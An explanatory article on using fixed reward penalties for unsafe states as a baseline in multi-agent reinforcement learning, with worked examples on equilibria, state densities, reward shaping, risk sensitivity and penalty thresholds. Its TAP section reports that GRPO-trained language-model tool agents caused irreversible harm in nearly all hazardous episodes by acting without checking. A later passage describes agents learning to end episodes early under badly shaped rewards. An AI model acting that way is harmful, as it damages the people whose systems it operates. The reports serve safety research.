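# Reward penalties for unsafe states as a baseline in multi-agent reinforcement learning

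## Agents, equilibria and requirements on which states are visited

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Designers often have other requirements too, such as that a robot should not run its battery flat or that two vehicles should not block each other's way. The simplest way to add such a requirement is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent is in an unwanted situation, and then train as usual. Researchers who work with several learning agents also use this penalty as a baseline, a simple method against which they compare a new one. *Learning Density-Based Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a baseline under the name "risk-sensitive reward modification", but for only one of the three kinds of requirement it studies. Understanding why requires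 knowing what an equilibrium between learning agents is and how to count the time they spend in a state.

### One agent

At each time step, a delivery robot in a warehouse is in some state, which might consist of its position and whether the way ahead is clear. It picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

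The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.99. At that value, a reward 69 steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard aim of training as finding a policy with the highest expected return.

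### Two agents at a crossing

When two such robots share a narrow crossing, we can model them with a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor. Unlike in the single-agent case, the next state depends on the joint action, which consists of the actions all agents take at once, and each agent $i$ has its own reward $r_i$. A joint policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each joint action in each state.

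A joint policy does not have to consist of a separate policy for each agent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the difference in terms of code. Independent agents each make a separate call to a random number generator, while a general joint policy can make one call and give each agent its part of the result, as a traffic light does.

Suppose each robot can slow down or drive on, with the following rewards for a single encounter. The first number in each cell is robot 1's reward. Garrido-Merchán uses the same numbers for the game of chicken.

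| | Robot 2 slows down | Robot 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 slows down** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Robot 1 drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The total is highest, at 12, when both robots slow down. That outcome is not stable, because either robot could get 7 instead of 6 by driving on. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. This game has three. In two of them, one robot always gives way, and the total is 9. In the third, each robot drives on with probability 1/3, and the expected total is 9.33.

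In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinating device draws a joint action from a known distribution and recommends to each agent only its own part. The joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. Suppose the device picks "both slow down" half the time, and each of the two outcomes where only one robot slows down a quarter of the time. A robot told to drive on knows that the other will slow down, so it gets 7 by following the recommendation and 6 by departing from it. If a robot is told to slow down, the other slows down with probability 2/3, and the expected reward is 14/3 for either choice. Neither robot therefore gains by departing. The expected total is 10.5, which is higher than in any Nash equilibrium of the game, and the rewards are unchanged.

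Regret puts a number on the temptation. For agent $i$ in state $s$, with recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$, Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{reg}_\pi(s,i,a_i,a_i') = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,a_i)}\big[\,Q_i^\pi(s,a_i',a_{-i}) - Q_i^\pi(s,a_i,a_{-i})\,\big]$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. A joint policy is a correlated equilibrium when every such regret is zero or less. In the single encounter above the two regrets are −1, for ignoring "drive on", and 0, for ignoring "slow down".

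The formula uses $Q$ rather than the immediate reward, so it accounts for future rewards. Suppose the encounters repeat, and whenever both robots drive on, they jam the crossing and spend the next step backing out for no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same device, a robot's expected return is 525 from a clear crossing and 519.75 from a jammed one. A robot that ignores "slow down" now has a one-in-three risk of a jam, and its regret drops from 0 to about −1.73. The device could therefore recommend "both slow down" more than half the time, and its recommendations would still form an equilibrium.

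### What makes this equilibrium easier to find, and which one to pick

In a game played only once, the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming, a standard technique, can find one quickly. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium involve products of the agents' separate probabilities. Finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class that researchers believe has no efficient general algorithm.

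This advantage shrinks once there are many states. Zhang and colleagues point out that $Q$ depends on the policy, so both are unknown and the inequalities are no longer linear. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for stationary joint policies, which apply the same rule at every time step. The proof needs only two players who take turns, and it covers even the coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which an agent must commit to its departure before it sees the recommendation. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that the difficulty remains when only one player controls how the state changes. If the rule may vary from step to step, one can find an equilibrium efficiently by working backwards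 from a distant last step. For the stationary policies that Zhang and colleagues use, linear programming still helps, but only as one step in a loop that holds the $Q$ values fixed, solves for a policy, updates the values and repeats.

A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so a learning algorithm also needs a rule for choosing one. Utilitarian selection takes the equilibrium with the highest total reward over all agents. For a single encounter at the crossing, that total is 10.5. The outcome with a total of 12 cannot be selected because it is not an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues built their baselines on utilitarian CE-Q, a learning algorithm that makes this choice from its current estimates of $Q$. Because the rule depends only on reward, it does not distinguish between two equilibria with the same total, even if one of them jams the crossing every tenth step.

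### Counting visits

The state density measures how much time the agents spend in a state:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

The density of a state $s$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under joint policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. Zhang and colleagues took it from Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), who introduced limits on it in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The agents are in exactly one state at every step, so the densities of all states sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, rather than to 1 as a probability density would. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sum is 100, so a density of 10 means that the agents spend 10% of discounted time in that state.

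Density measures discounted time, which gives earlier steps more weight, so very different patterns of visits can produce similar densities. A state that the agents occupy at every tenth step forever, starting with the first, has a density of about 10.5, while a state that they occupy for only the first ten steps has a density of about 9.6.

The occupancy measure $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ keeps the same count for each pair of a state and a joint action; summed over joint actions, it gives the state density. Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. A table $f$ has to satisfy a flow equation in every state $s$:

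$$\sum_{a} f(s,a) = \eta(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_{a} P(s\mid s',a)\,f(s',a)$$

The left side is the total count for $s$. The right side covers the two ways of reaching $s$, which are starting there, with probability $\eta(s)$, and arriving from some state $s'$ by a joint action $a$ that leads to $s$ with probability $P(s\mid s',a)$. The factor $\gamma$ appears because the arrival comes one step later.

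Suppose the robots start at a clear crossing and each independently drives on with probability 1/3, so that both drive on with probability 1/9. The equation then gives the clear state a density of 90.1. The pair "clear, both drive on" has one ninth of that density, 10.0, and each such occasion produces a jam one step later. The density of the jammed state is therefore 0.99 times 10.0, or 9.9, and the two densities sum to 100, as they should.

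Conversely, any non-negative table that satisfies the flow equation is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. Dividing each entry by its state's total recovers the policy's probabilities: $\pi(a\mid s) = f(s,a)/\sum_{a'} f(s,a')$. (In a state that the agents never reach, the total is zero and any probabilities can be used.) *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) credits the result to a textbook by Puterman. One can therefore search over tables instead of policies. The tables are easier to handle because they form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents (*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

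Expected return has a very simple form in these terms. Each visit to a pair $(s,a)$ earns agent $i$ the reward $r_i(s,a)$, and the occupancy measure already contains the discounted number of visits, so

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s}\sum_{a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$$

This sum is linear in the visits, so doubling the visits to a pair doubles its contribution. For the independent robots the sum is 40.0 × 6 + 20.0 × 2 + 20.0 × 7, or about 420 each with exact figures. With the coordinating device, the crossing is always clear, the average reward per step is 5.25 and the return is 525. The time spent in a jam is also a sum of entries in the same table, so a designer can weigh reward against jams using one set of unknowns.

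Authors scale the occupancy measure differently. Kushwaha and colleagues multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1 and can be read as a share of discounted time. A return computed from the scaled measure must be divided by $1-\gamma$, but their formula for the return omits this division.

### Three requirements on visits

Zhang and colleagues separate the agents' objectives from the designers' objectives. The reward requirement is that the joint policy be an equilibrium. The three kinds of non-reward requirements concern the states that the agents pass through. $N(S)$ denotes the number of steps that the agents spend in a set of states $S$ during a run of states $s_0, \dots, s_n$.

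- **Safety:** $N(S^*) = 0$. The agents never enter the unsafe states $S^*$. A robot's low-battery condition is one example.
- **Frequency:** $N(S^*)/(n+1) = c$. The agents spend a set share $c$ of their time in $S^*$. A robot might run in high-efficiency mode 30% of the time and in normal mode for the other 70%.
- **Fairness:** $N(S_1) = N(S_2)$. The agents visit two sets of states equally often. A team of drones with two charging stations might use both at the same rate, to avoid queues.

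In terms of densities, safety requires $\sum_{s\in S^*}\rho^\pi(s) = 0$. The frequency requirement is $\sum_{s\in S^*}\rho^\pi(s) = c/(1-\gamma)$, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the 30% for the high-efficiency mode becomes a density of 30. Fairness requires $\sum_{s\in S_1}\rho^\pi(s) = \sum_{s\in S_2}\rho^\pi(s)$. When a policy misses its target, the distance between the two sides of the equation is a natural measure of the error, and Zhang and colleagues choose among equilibria by minimizing that distance.

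The two versions agree for safety, because a density of zero means that the agents have no chance of entering an unsafe state at any step. They can differ for the other two requirements, since a density is an average over all possible runs. For example, a drone team might choose one of two charging stations by coin toss and always use that one. Averaged over many runs, both stations get equal use, so the density version of fairness holds, but in every run one station has a queue while the other stands idle.

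### Why state these demands apart from the reward

Zhang and colleagues object to writing every requirement into the reward, because a reward function seldom captures all that a designer cares about, and a robot may earn a high reward precisely by making a risky manoeuvre. It is also hard to choose the size of a penalty. A warehouse manager may know that jams should take up less than 1% of the time, but probably does not know how many units of reward to subtract for a jam.

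Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard the conversion is. They trained a single agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, keeping off forbidden terrain at least 99% of the time and not running out of energy at least 99% of the time. They gave each demand its own penalty in the reward and tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale. With the marker alone, all seven sizes met the demand. With the terrain added, 2 of 49 combinations met both demands and still did the main task well. With all three demands, none of the 343 combinations did. Seven sizes make a coarse grid, and a finer one might have found a combination that worked. But each demand set only a minimum, which leaves more room than requiring exactly 30% would.

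Roy and colleagues proposed directly specifying the desired share of time for a behaviour. The agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The discounted sum of this cost, divided by the sum of the discount weights, is easy to interpret as a share of time. Qin and colleagues argue similarly for densities, which have a physical meaning and don't require designing and tuning a cost function. They acknowledge that for a single state, a cost of 1 per visit achieves the same thing. The density form is needed when a great many states each have their own limit, but for one unsafe set or two charging stations it is only more convenient.

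A numerical requirement also makes methods comparable, because each method's joint policy can be checked for how close it comes to the number. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One trains utilitarian CE-Q on a reward with the penalty subtracted, and the other leaves the reward unchanged and adds an explicit limit on the density error. They used the second for all three requirements but the penalty only for safety, because they did not know of a canonical way to write a penalty for frequency or fairness. Such a comparison is informative only if the baseline was given a fair chance to perform well, which for a penalty depends largely on the size of the constant.

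## What the penalty does and why it is called risk-sensitive

Reward modification changes a Markov game in one respect. In every unsafe state, each agent's reward drops by the penalty size $P$, whatever the agents do there:

$$r_i'(s,a)=\begin{cases} r_i(s,a)-P & \text{if } s\in S^*\\ r_i(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty leaves the states, actions, transition probabilities and learning algorithm unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe the same step as adding a negative constant $p$ and label each version of the baseline by the constant's size, as in "RM-1.5".

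### From the reward to the return

Putting the changed reward into the formula for the expected return, which weights each reward by its entry in the occupancy measure, gives

$$J_i'(\pi)=\sum_{s}\sum_{a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)-P\sum_{s\in S^*}\sum_{a}\rho^\pi(s,a)=J_i(\pi)-P\sum_{s\in S^*}\rho^\pi(s)$$

The new return is the old return minus $P$ times the density of the unsafe states. For the two robots that choose independently at the crossing, the old return was about 420 each and the density of the jammed state was 9.9. A penalty of 10 lowers their return to about 321 each. The robots that follow the coordinating device never jam the crossing, so their return stays at 525.

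$P$ thus sets how much extra reward is needed to offset time in unsafe states. At $P=10$ and a discount factor of 0.99, behaviour that adds one percentage point of jams, a density of 1, must bring more than 10 extra units of return to be worthwhile. Under utilitarian selection, which adds up the rewards of both robots, the combined gain must exceed $2P$ per unit of density, because both robots receive the penalty.

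The formula depends only on the total density, so ten unsafe visits in one run out of ten lower the expected return as much as one visit in every run, apart from differences in discounting. A policy that never enters an unsafe state has the same return at any $P$, so if a single agent's best policy was already safe, it remains the best.

The penalty depends on the state, so it does not single out the action that led there. Once the crossing is jammed, both robots lose $P$ whatever they do next, although the mistake came one step earlier. The learner connects the penalty to that earlier action through the $Q$ function. With the penalty, an action's $Q$ value is its value without the penalty minus $P$ times the expected discounted number of unsafe visits from that point on.

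### A short unsafe route and a long safe one

Suppose a single robot receives a reward of 100 for delivering a parcel, and the episode then ends. The short route takes 5 steps and passes through a zone full of forklifts at steps 2 and 3. The long route takes 15 steps and avoids the zone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the short route has a return of $100\times0.99^5=95.1$ and the long route has a return of $100\times0.99^{15}=86.0$, so the short route is best without a penalty.

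On the short route, the forklift zone has a density of $0.99^2+0.99^3=1.95$. The penalty lowers that route's return to $95.1-1.95P$ and leaves the long route at 86.0. The two are equal at

$$P=\frac{95.1-86.0}{1.95}\approx 4.66$$

Below this value the robot should still take the short route. Above it, the long route is best, and raising $P$ further changes nothing.

Many hazards are less certain than this. Suppose the short route runs beside the zone and the robot strays into it on one trip in ten, for the same two steps and without losing time. The density falls to 0.195 and the switching point rises to 46.6. The penalty has to be larger when visits are rarer, because the learner weights the loss by its probability.

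### Per step, on entry, or by ending the episode

Not every author who penalizes unsafe states charges for each step spent there, as Zhang and colleagues do. Some charge once on entry, and others end the episode when the agent enters. The choice affects how large $P$ has to be, as the first version of the delivery example shows:

| Variant | What the agent loses | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ on every step in an unsafe state | $P$ × density of the unsafe states | 4.66 |
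| $P$ once per entry | $P$ × discounted number of entries | 9.28 |
| Episode ends on entry, with a penalty of $P$ | $P$ × discounted probability of entry, and all later reward | none: the long route is best even at $P=0$ |

A penalty for each step in an unsafe state gives the agent a reason to leave. With a single penalty on entry, a robot that stays among the forklifts for 50 steps receives the same penalty as one that drives straight through.

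*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalizes both passing through bad regions and ending the episode badly. The penalties form a hierarchy in which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a multiplier of 10, the penalty is 1 for passing through a bad region, 10 for passing through the worst kind of region or ending badly, and 100 for the worst ending.

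Methods also differ in how they end an episode. *ROSARL* (2023) treats unsafe states as final and looks for the smallest penalty on reaching one that still yields a safe policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) keeps the agent in the unsafe state and applies a penalty $C$ at every step from then on. The discounted total is $C/(1-\gamma)$, or $100C$ at a discount factor of 0.99, so a value of $C$ that looks modest can add up to a very large penalty. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) justifies ending the episode by arguing that an ideal policy never breaks a constraint, so the agent need not learn what to do afterwards.

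Real robots sometimes have to keep going after a violation, but an agent learns nothing about recovering from one if every violation cuts off all future reward. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, addresses this problem by cutting off future reward only with some probability, which grows with the size of the violation.

Ending the episode can even reward the behaviour it is meant to prevent. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) points out that an agent whose rewards are mostly negative may do best to end the episode as early as possible. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and only 10 for delivering the parcel. The long route has a return of −5.4, while driving into the forklift zone at step 2 ends the episode with a return of −2.0. A penalty above 3.5 for ending the episode would correct this, as would a large enough bonus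 for each step the robot continues.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies a related flaw in *CaT*'s scheme. The probability of termination shrinks the current step's penalties as well as its rewards, so a robot that violates one constraint is penalized less for everything else it does wrong. The paper fixes this by making every reward term non-negative and rewarding good behaviour instead of penalizing bad behaviour.

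In a game with several agents, ending the episode would also let one agent's mistake stop the run for all of them. It changes the transition probabilities too, and therefore the density of every other state. The per-step penalty does not interrupt the game or change these probabilities, and its total is proportional to the density that Zhang and colleagues measure.

### The contrast with potential-based shaping

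Adding terms to a reward, known as reward shaping, is common and is usually done to speed up learning, but it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not punished for driving away from it, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

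Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such accidents. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. The return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in at least some environments.

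Giving the forklift zone a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of 0 does not change which route is best. Entering the zone subtracts 9.9 from the reward, staying for another step adds 0.1, and leaving adds 10. After discounting, these changes sum to exactly zero, so the short route remains the best at any potential. Ending the episode inside the zone also cancels the penalty, because the method requires a potential of zero in every final state. A constant penalty is not cancelled, so it can change the route.

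Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium, and that no other form of added reward can guarantee this for all games. *ARMS* (2026), which automatically generates shaping rewards for agents that are seldom rewarded, includes this property in its framework. Shaping also preserves correlated equilibria, because it lowers all of agent $i$'s $Q$ values in a state by the same amount, $\Phi_i(s)$, and regret is a difference between two $Q$ values in the same state.

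Reward modification does not guarantee that the best policy or the selected equilibrium will stay the same. Such a guarantee would defeat its purpose, because the designer wants a different policy or equilibrium if the original passes through unsafe states.

### Risk as the spread of the return

The penalty subtracts a constant from the reward in unwanted states. Zhang and colleagues call this "risk-sensitive reward modification", a name they also use for adding terms that penalize the variance of the return. Of the four works they cite as examples, only one is about unwanted states. In the other three, risk means the spread of the return or its worst outcomes.

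A standard way to make a learner averse to spread is exponential utility. Instead of the average return $\mathbb{E}[R]$, the learner maximizes

$$U=\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where a negative $\beta$ gives bad outcomes extra weight. If the return is certain, $U$ equals the return.

On the short route, the robot strays into the forklift zone on one trip in ten. At $P=40$, its return is 17.1 on that trip and 95.1 on the other nine, for an average of 87.3. The long route averages 86.0, so a learner that maximizes the average return takes the short route. With $\beta=-0.1$, the short route has a utility of only about 40, while the long route's utility is still 86.0. A learner that maximizes $U$ therefore takes the long route, even though the rewards and penalty are the same.

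Other methods act during learning. Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm transforms the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent predicted and what it then observed, so that outcomes worse than predicted can count for more than better ones. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, applies a utility function to the same error and produces behaviour that resembles how people treat gains and losses differently.

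A constant penalty does none of this. It changes the reward, but the learner still maximizes an average, so reward modification is not risk-sensitive in this sense.

### Tail-aware training of language-model agents

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the distinction can matter for language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The requests are harmless, and acting on them directly usually works, but a hidden hazard occasionally makes the same action cause irreversible damage. On SafeTask, the paper's set of 1,295 such tasks, the hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes on average. The agent can check first, which has a small downside in every episode.

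The usual training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts with above-average rewards. Tail-aware post-training (TAP) replaces the average with exponential utility. An attempt whose reward is one standard deviation lower than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. Dong and colleagues trained three models with each method and measured how often the agent caused harm when the hazard was present:

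| Share of hazardous episodes with harm, SafeTask | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalties × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

Every model became more harmful after training with GRPO and less harmful after training with TAP. TAP's improvement was small for OLMo-3-7B, and more than half of the hazardous episodes still ended in harm. On CAPE-Bench, another benchmark, TAP reduced Qwen3-8B's harm from 31.2% to zero, whereas GRPO raised it to 86.3%.

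Raising $P$ doesn't help in the column for larger penalties because GRPO standardizes the rewards in each group of attempts, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and the eighth incurs a penalty, the eighth gets a standardized score of −2.65 however large the penalty is. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that with raw rewards a larger penalty could make checking the better choice, just as the delivery robot switches to the long route at $P=46.6$.

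### Risk as the chance of an unsafe state

Of the four works, only *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) is about unwanted states. They consider error states, which end the run, and define a policy's risk as the probability that a run ends in one. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return corresponds to the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the same number when lives are at stake.

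This kind of risk is the probability of reaching an error state, which equals the expected value of a variable that is 1 if a run reaches an error state and 0 otherwise. A penalty can therefore act on it directly. Geibel and Wysotzki maximize the return times a weight $\xi$, minus the risk. They show that if the return and the risk use the same discount factor, this is equivalent to subtracting $1/\xi$ from the reward on entering an error state.

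A policy can have low variance and still be risky in this sense. In one of Geibel and Wysotzki's tests, an agent controlled the outflow of a tank for 16 steps while the inflow varied at random. The reward was highest when the outflow was exactly 0.8, and the level had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that always chooses 0.8 gets the best possible return in every run, so the return has zero variance and its worst case equals its best. With the average inflows, however, the level under this policy peaks at 0.74, and with the fluctuations they assumed, it exceeds 0.75 at that point in about 30% of runs. They also tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on the tank, and it learned to choose 0.8 whatever its setting for risk aversion, because it uses only the return, which is the same whether or not the level leaves the safe range.

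Reward modification fits this second sense of risk a little loosely. The penalty per step acts on the density of the unsafe states, and the same density can come from brief visits in every run or long visits in a few. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is much higher in the first case. Once a policy meets the safety requirement, this difference disappears because the density and the probability are both zero.

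The two senses are mathematically related. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, start from the fact that the probability of staying safe throughout a run is the product of the probabilities of staying safe at each step. An agent with a 99% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. A product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so maximizing the long-run chance of staying safe becomes a problem with exponential utility. Lin and colleagues prefer this to limiting the expected total cost, which in their view averages a momentary danger over the whole run. A car, for example, must keep its distance at all times, not just on average. The same objection applies to a constant penalty if the resulting policy still visits unsafe states.

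Geibel and Wysotzki object to large negative rewards for a different reason. The best policy under such rewards will generally avoid the error states, but the designer does not know how much risk remains. Geibel and Wysotzki would rather limit the probability of reaching an error state and maximize the return within that limit. They measured the risk of each policy with 1,000 test runs after training, but that is too late to help choose $P$. Before training, the designer cannot tell what probability a penalty of 50 will produce. A larger penalty cannot always remove the remaining risk either. In a harder version of the tank test, with limits on the concentrations of two substances as well as on the level, the lowest risk that their agent reached was 6.2%, even when it ignored the reward and minimized risk alone.

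## How large the penalty must be for a single agent

If an agent can avoid unsafe states altogether, a large enough penalty makes avoiding them its best policy. The delivery robot switched to the long route at $P=4.66$, but finding that number required knowing the exact return of both routes. Designers rarely know the exact returns, so researchers have looked for thresholds that depend on less detailed information, such as the range of the rewards and how soon failure follows a mistake.

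### States from which failure is still avoidable

A robot driving towards a wall too fast to stop in time has not crashed yet, but it will crash whatever it does. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles such states with a concept from control theory called the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever if it acts well. The speeding robot is outside the kernel. A policy is safe if it always keeps the agent inside the kernel.

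Massiani and colleagues study systems in which the state and action fully determine the next state. The penalty $P$ applies once, when failure ends the run. They also assume that from any state outside the kernel, failure comes within $T_f$ steps whatever the agent does.

Their threshold comes from comparing the worst case of staying in the kernel with the best case of leaving it. An agent that stays receives at least $R_{\text{stay}}$, the lowest reward for a step that keeps it inside. After that, it can count on at least $V_{\min}$, the lowest return that the best safe policy has from any state in the kernel. An agent that leaves receives at most $R_{\text{out}}$ for the step itself and at most $R_U$ for each of the next $T_f+1$ steps. It also incurs the penalty, which discounting shrinks to no less than $\gamma^{T_f}P$. Leaving is therefore worse if

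$$R_{\text{out}}+\gamma\left(R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{T_f}P\right)<R_{\text{stay}}+\gamma V_{\min}$$

Solving for $P$ gives the threshold

$$P^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

This number is finite because the rewards are bounded and the penalty is always multiplied by at least $\gamma^{T_f}$. Without a limit on the time to failure, an agent might be able to postpone failure so long that discounting would make any fixed penalty negligible.

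Above $P^*$, every optimal policy is safe. It is also the best of the safe policies, because $P$ does not affect their returns. Raising $P$ further only lowers the returns of unsafe policies, which were already suboptimal. In theory, then, the penalty can be arbitrarily large without changing which policies are optimal.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a lowest safe value of 0, the formula gives these thresholds:

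| Discount factor | Failure at once ($T_f=0$) | Within 5 steps | Within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 24.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 9.8 | 82.4 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away has 12% of its weight, so it must be about eight times larger to have the same effect as an immediate one. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one bad state inevitably leads to another, it is better to penalize the earlier one. If a designer can recognize when the robot is going too fast to brake in time, penalizing that state instead of the crash would lower the threshold in the table from 82.4 to 2.1.

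In the games that Zhang and colleagues study, play continues after an unsafe state. Massiani and colleagues note that the threshold must then be higher, because the agent can still collect rewards after failing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, the total discounted reward can reach 100. Replacing the sum over $T_f+1$ steps with 100 raises the threshold for failure within 5 steps from 7.2 to about 106. This figure is cautious because it assumes that the agent receives the penalty only once and then earns the highest reward forever.

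### How the reward changes the threshold

In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot drives along a shelf and can fall off the edge. Its reward is badly designed on purpose. The robot receives −1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it falls. The shelf takes 5 units of time to cross and the fall takes 1. Time is continuous, and a reward at time $t$ has the weight $e^{-t/\tau}$, so a larger $\tau$ gives later rewards more weight.

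For this robot the threshold can be computed exactly. As the robot becomes more patient, the threshold falls from 27.0 at $\tau=0.25$ to 4.2 at $\tau=1.5$, then rises to 5.9 at $\tau=100$. An impatient robot gives very little weight to a crash one unit of time away. A very patient robot gives the crash more weight, but it also gives nearly full weight to the five units of negative reward on the way to the far end, which makes falling more attractive.

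Their other example is a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a discount factor of 0.6, they computed the threshold for three reward functions:

- With a reward of 1 at the target position and speed and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being near the target position at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. A satellite can collect this reward while passing through the right position too fast to be saved.
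- With a reward of −1 for high speed and a small cost for using the thruster, it had to be 136. Some states in the kernel now had lower values than states from which failure was certain.

The only rewards that can raise the threshold are positive ones outside the kernel and negative ones inside it. A penalty that worked for one reward function may therefore be too small after a designer adds a term to speed up learning, even if the new term is no larger than the old ones.

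### A penalty that continues forever

Thomas, Luo and Ma derived a simpler bound in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, where the penalty of $C$ recurs at every step after a failure. The argument again compares a worst case with a best case. Let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest rewards, and let $H$ be the largest possible number of steps from an unsafe action to the unsafe state. At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action receives $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on:

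$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})-C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever, so its return can be at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than the second, and multiplying both by $1-\gamma$, gives

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

(The paper's assumption starts counting one step later, in the state that follows the unsafe action. Its own $H$ must be raised by one for the proof to hold.)

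This bound agrees with Massiani and colleagues' threshold except for one reward. If failure comes within 5 steps of leaving the kernel, $H$ is 6, counting the step that leaves it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ must exceed 0.062, which adds up to 6.2 over all later steps. Their threshold is 7.2 because they let the agent collect a last reward, worth up to 1, in the failure state.

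Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random dynamics, which they did not test. They call an action $p$-safe if the agent can keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below $p$ after taking it. Any other action must lead to an unsafe state within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of the resulting conditions is

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^{H})-(1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^{H}-p}$$

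A positive $C$ can meet this condition only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. Yet according to the paper, $q$ can never be greater than $p$, which rules out every positive $C$. The extension can work only if there is a gap in risk between safe and dangerous actions. With the same rewards and discount factor as before, $C$ must exceed 0.38 if every action either carries a risk below 10% or leads to an unsafe state within 6 steps at least 80% of the time. This is about six times the value without randomness. If the risks of the available actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method gives no bound.

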